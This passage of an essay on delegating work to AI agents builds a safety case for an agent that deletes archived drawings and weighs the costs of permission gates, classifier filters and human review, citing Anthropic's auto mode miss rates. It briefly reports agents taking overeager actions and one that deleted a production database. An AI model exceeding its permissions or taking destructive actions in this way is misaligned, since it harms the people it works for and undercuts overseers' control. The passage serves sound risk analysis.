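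The aviation target is much further out of reach. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing can be impossible for complex systems, so manufacturers also rely on analysis and strictly controlled development. They can combine the failure rates of pumps and sensors, which have long service records. A language model has no parts with such records, and its vendor may replace it within months. The FAA also warns that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

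Its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is more useful to a principal, because anyone can check a design against it without knowing a failure rate. The PocketOS setup would have failed this check because one request with one stray token could delete the production database.

According to HSE, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to respond correctly one time in ten, or at best one time in 100. Anthropic's testers failed 86% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because a plant operator gets a clear alarm and has practised the response. So a principal who assumes that human review will catch 90% of dangerous actions should make sure that reviewers work under conditions similar to the operator's.

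### A safety case for one delegated task

A principal cannot tell from any single number whether an agent is safe enough, and so needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence. Other industries use a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk.

Suppose an architecture firm wants an agent to delete about 20,000 obsolete drawings a year from its archive. The main claim is that each year the firm will permanently lose fewer than one drawing it still needs. The table lists the supporting claims.

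| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of deletions are wrong | An architect checked 600 proposed deletions and found no errors | The vendor may change the model |
| The agent can delete only from the archive | Test deletions elsewhere failed | Someone may widen its access later |
| Deleted drawings stay recoverable for 90 days | Staff restore 50 random drawings every month | One company hosts both copies |
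| Staff notice 99% of wrong deletions within 90 days | Staff caught 57 of 60 needed drawings that a manager had added to the weekly deletion lists | Nobody may open an old drawing for years |

The last claim fails because, at the 0.5% limit, the agent would wrongly delete 100 drawings a year, and staff who catch 95% of them would miss five, which would be lost permanently. A better model might help, but keeping deleted drawings for ten years would probably be cheaper. The firm would then have to show that people notice wrong deletions within ten years, which is a much easier claim to support.

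Writing the argument down also shows which evidence will still hold when the vendor changes the model. The first claim needs new tests after every change, but the limits on access and the 90-day recovery period don't depend on which model the agent runs.

Safety cases have often been unreliable when the people writing them already believed the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Someone with no stake in the project should therefore try to refute the firm's safety argument before the agent starts work.

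In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November it adopted them as part of its safeguards, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. This is a welcome step, but OpenAI's safety cases cover its models and can't show whether a customer's access token grants too many permissions or whether the customer's backups work, so the customer still needs its own safety case.

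### What safeguards cost

Every safeguard also delays or blocks some useful work. Blocks can be common even with a gate that users like. According to Anthropic, about 10% of auto mode sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks prevented damage, and others presumably just slowed the agent down.

In auto mode's results from March 2026, the quick filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together, but it missed only 6.6% of overeager actions instead of 17%. For the company with 10,000 actions, using the quick filter alone would stop about 806 more harmless actions a year, which would cost about $24,200 if each took $30 of somebody's time. It would also prevent about 1.6 unrepaired failures a year. Using the quick filter alone is therefore worthwhile if an unrepaired failure costs more than about $15,500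 on average.

This assumes that people leave the gate switched on. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. If more than about 11% of actions bypassed the strict gate, it would miss more overall than a looser gate that everyone kept on. If a quarter bypassed it, its overall miss rate would be about 30%.

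Tight permissions have a similar problem. If an agent keeps lacking permissions it needs, its user may give it an administrator's password. In Noyan's test, one model lacked a permission it needed on 21% of tasks. Noyan notes that a system that observes without enforcing its limits avoids this problem. A company could start that way, see which tasks the limits would have broken, and fix the limits before enforcing them, but the agent would have its full access in the meantime.

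The restrictions should also depend on how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### When the human alternative is worse

The risk that remains may be smaller than the risk of leaving the work to people. Suppose people would get 1% of the same 10,000 actions wrong, twice the agents' rate, but could repair 90% of their errors because they notice them sooner. People would then have ten failures a year, while the agents would have 1.7 with the better gate and 12 with the worse one, so whether to delegate would depend on the gate.

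But software can check people's commands too. If the better gate worked equally well on their errors, only about 1.1 failures would remain, and the agents would be worth using only if they were cheaper or faster.

Some emergency responses are automated because an operator may respond too late or not at all. Chemical plants, for example, have long used automatic trips, which shut down a process when it leaves its safe range. HSE recommends simple technology over complex for such jobs. If a fixed rule can recognise the emergency, a short program is therefore a better choice than an AI agent. An agent makes more sense when the response depends on interpreting the situation, such as working out which of several accounts an intruder is using.

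In other cases, the work probably won't get done unless an agent does it. Suppose a company has 400 servers and one administrator, who is four months behind on security updates. An agent that installs the updates might break one server in 100, and the administrator would spend an afternoon rebuilding each one from a backup. Without the updates, an intruder might steal customer records, and restoring a backup wouldn't undo the theft. The company should probably delegate, with the agent updating ten servers at a time and waiting a day between batches, so that one faulty update can't take down all 400.
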